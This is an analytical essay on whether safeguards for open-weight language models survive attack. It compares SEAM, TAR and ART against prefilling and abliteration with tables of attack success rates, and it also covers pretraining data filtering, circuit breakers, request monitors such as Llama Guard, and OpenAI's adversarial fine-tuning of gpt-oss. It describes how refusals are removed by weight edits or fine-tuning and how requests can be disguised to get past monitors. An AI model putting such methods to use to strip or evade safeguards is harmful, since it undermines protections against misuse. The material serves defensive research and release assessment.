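Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether defenses against fine-tuning also stop prefilling and abliteration. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with TAR and with SEAM, a defense that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities.

SEAM works through gradients, which show how a small change in the weights would affect a loss. If $g_h$ is the gradient for harmful text and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless text, a fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful text changes the loss on harmless text by about

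$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_h.$$

SEAM trains the model so that its gradients on harmless and harmful text, $g_b$ and $g_h$, point in opposing directions. Because $g_b\cdot g_h$ is then negative, a fine-tuning step that lowers the loss on harmful text raises the loss on harmless text, and the model gets worse at everything else. Prefilling and abliteration involve no fine-tuning steps, so they never trigger this damage.

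The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Version | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Original | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |

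Prefilling looks weak here because the team used one fixed phrase of agreement for every request. Struppek and colleagues had found that general promises of help work less well than other prefills. The team tried 96 variants of abliteration and counted the attack as successful on a request if any variant worked, so the table can't show which attack is better with equal effort.

A fairer test allowed fewer variants. On BeaverTails, a single variant chosen at random succeeded against SEAM 4% of the time, but one chosen beforehand for how well it worked on other requests succeeded 58% of the time. With five variants chosen this way, the rate was 69%. An attacker therefore has to search for a good edit, but the search is short and the same edit can be reused for many requests.

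TAR held up better than SEAM, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives 33% in one place and 77% in another for abliteration on HarmBench, a third set of requests. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%, which would put off many legitimate users.

The team then developed abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains a model to remain safe after simulated abliteration. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, combining ART with TAR lowered the ASR from 77% to 43% after fine-tuning and from 99% to 67% after abliteration. An attacker who chose abliteration would still have succeeded on most requests.

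*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which appears to describe the same experiments, concludes that current defenses have not moved beyond shallow alignment. The evidence supports this only loosely, because changing the first few tokens of the answer had little effect here. The larger weakness was that a simple edit could remove refusal while leaving the model's knowledge in place.

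INSEP resists that kind of edit, but Brugere and colleagues did not test it against harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. A developer who combined several defenses would have to test the finished model against every type of attack.

### Refusing and not knowing

An attacker gains much less from removing a model's refusals if the model never learned the dangerous information. Suppose a developer wanted to keep bread recipes from users and removed every text about baking from the training data. A prefill might still make the model agree to give a recipe, but the model would have to invent the quantities and might leave out the yeast.

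O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some models a trained classifier then decided which of them to remove. Their strictest filter used keywords alone and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did and did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities in other subjects.

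The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, which took around 17 hours on two data-center processors. The models still had substantially less knowledge than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps.

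The effects of filtering also lasted through harmless fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for businesses that fine-tune a model on their own documents, because they could accidentally remove a less durable safeguard.

These results have limits. The fine-tuning data was only about 0.06% of the tokens used to train the models, so an attacker with more resources could fine-tune on much more. The tests relied mainly on multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge, and the models were small and had no formal training as chat assistants.

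A milder form of filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI removed hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Once trained not to refuse, the two models performed about equally well on biology tests. The researchers conclude that the reduction had no substantial effect. If so, an attacker might also gain little by adding the data back.

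Filtering probably works best for specialized facts that appear in few documents. Removing the ability to write a threatening letter would be much harder, because a model can combine ordinary letter-writing with an ordinary understanding of threats.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was not in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. In the bread example, a user could paste in a recipe and ask the model to adapt it for a different oven.

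Adding circuit breakers made filtered models resist answering even with the summary in the prompt. Filtering protected against fine-tuning, which defeats circuit breakers, so the combination did better than either safeguard alone.

But none of the models, even those that combined the filter with the circuit breaker, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned them and then asked questions with the answer in the prompt. Fine-tuning presumably weakened the circuit breaker, and the prompt then supplied the information the filter had removed.

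How serious this is depends on what the model adds. Someone who already has the right document may not need a model to repeat it, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone with a search tool can use the tool directly. A capable model could still help by explaining the document, finding mistakes in a plan or combining several sources. Multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt can't measure this help.

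### Monitoring the request

A prefill can't influence a monitor that reads only the request, because the monitor classifies the request before the answer begins. In Kwon's prefilling test, the probe that reads the request flagged every harmful request and none of the ordinary instructions, which is its normal accuracy.

Such a monitor still makes mistakes. Kwon's probe flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Training it on a wider range of examples helped it catch more harmful requests but raised that false-alarm rate to 64%. An attacker can also disguise the request to get past the monitor, a step that prefilling alone doesn't require.

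Like other system-level safeguards, a request monitor protects a model only where an operator chooses to run it. A company that hosts the model can replace the monitor when attackers find a weakness. A developer could train the model to monitor requests itself, but that behavior would also be stored in the weights, open to the same edits as a refusal.

Meta publishes a monitor of this kind, Llama Guard, as a separate model that can check both requests and answers. Businesses that use Llama decide whether to run it, and its performance is weak evidence of what Llama can do without it.

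### Deciding whether to release

If people can remove the safeguards, a developer should judge a model partly by how it behaves without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models were doing this rigorously. It notes that Meta generally did not report quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for Llama.

OpenAI did so before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and used specialist data and a web browser to train it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

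On a test of written questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused them all, so its score was a poor guide to what the model could do after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20% on the same test, but it remained below the experts on tests that involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, however, gpt-oss had not refused any of the tests, so removing refusals changed nothing. Further training improved the results only slightly. Every model failed completely in simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

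The team compared these results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly every internal test and slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in some areas of biology. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

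OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. But its attack on gpt-oss may have been weaker than a worst-case attack, because the team had limited data, used simple tools and did not try adding back the filtered pretraining text. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release, although it brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit, for further biology tests, in which the modified model performed about as well as o3.

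### Is partial protection worth having?

OpenAI's comparison with existing models follows an idea called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the risk of an open model should be assessed by how much the model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They found too little research at the time to assess this for several kinds of misuse. On this view, removable safeguards are no reason to withhold a model that adds little to existing dangers.

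By the same reasoning, safeguards on an ordinary model have less value, because someone who finds one model well protected can download an equally capable one that isn't. A developer's safeguards therefore matter most when its model is clearly more capable than the open alternatives, which is also when attackers have the strongest reason to remove them.

Judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond existing models, can mislead if every developer does it. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge. No single release looks important, but after ten of them the best available model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

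The pace of progress makes this problem more urgent. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are six to twelve months behind closed ones, consistent with the estimate of less than a year in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution. If the lag held, open models would have reached similar general capability by about July 2026. That wouldn't prove they are equally capable in biology, but a comparison with the models of August 2025 therefore can't justify releases today.

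Supporters of partial protection can argue that it helps when people have no wish to attack a model. A business can offer its customers a product that refuses harmful requests, and casual users face an obstacle to misuse. Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard is useful even if it survives only harmless fine-tuning, as long as its developer claims no more than that.

The main danger is that a developer or regulator mistakes such a safeguard for protection against determined attackers and approves a release on that basis. A defense can also hurt honest users by making the model worse, as TAR did. Resistance to prefilling can be worth adding if it takes few resources and leaves the model's other abilities intact. It doesn't justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals, because enough fine-tuning can still remove them, as Casper and colleagues warn.
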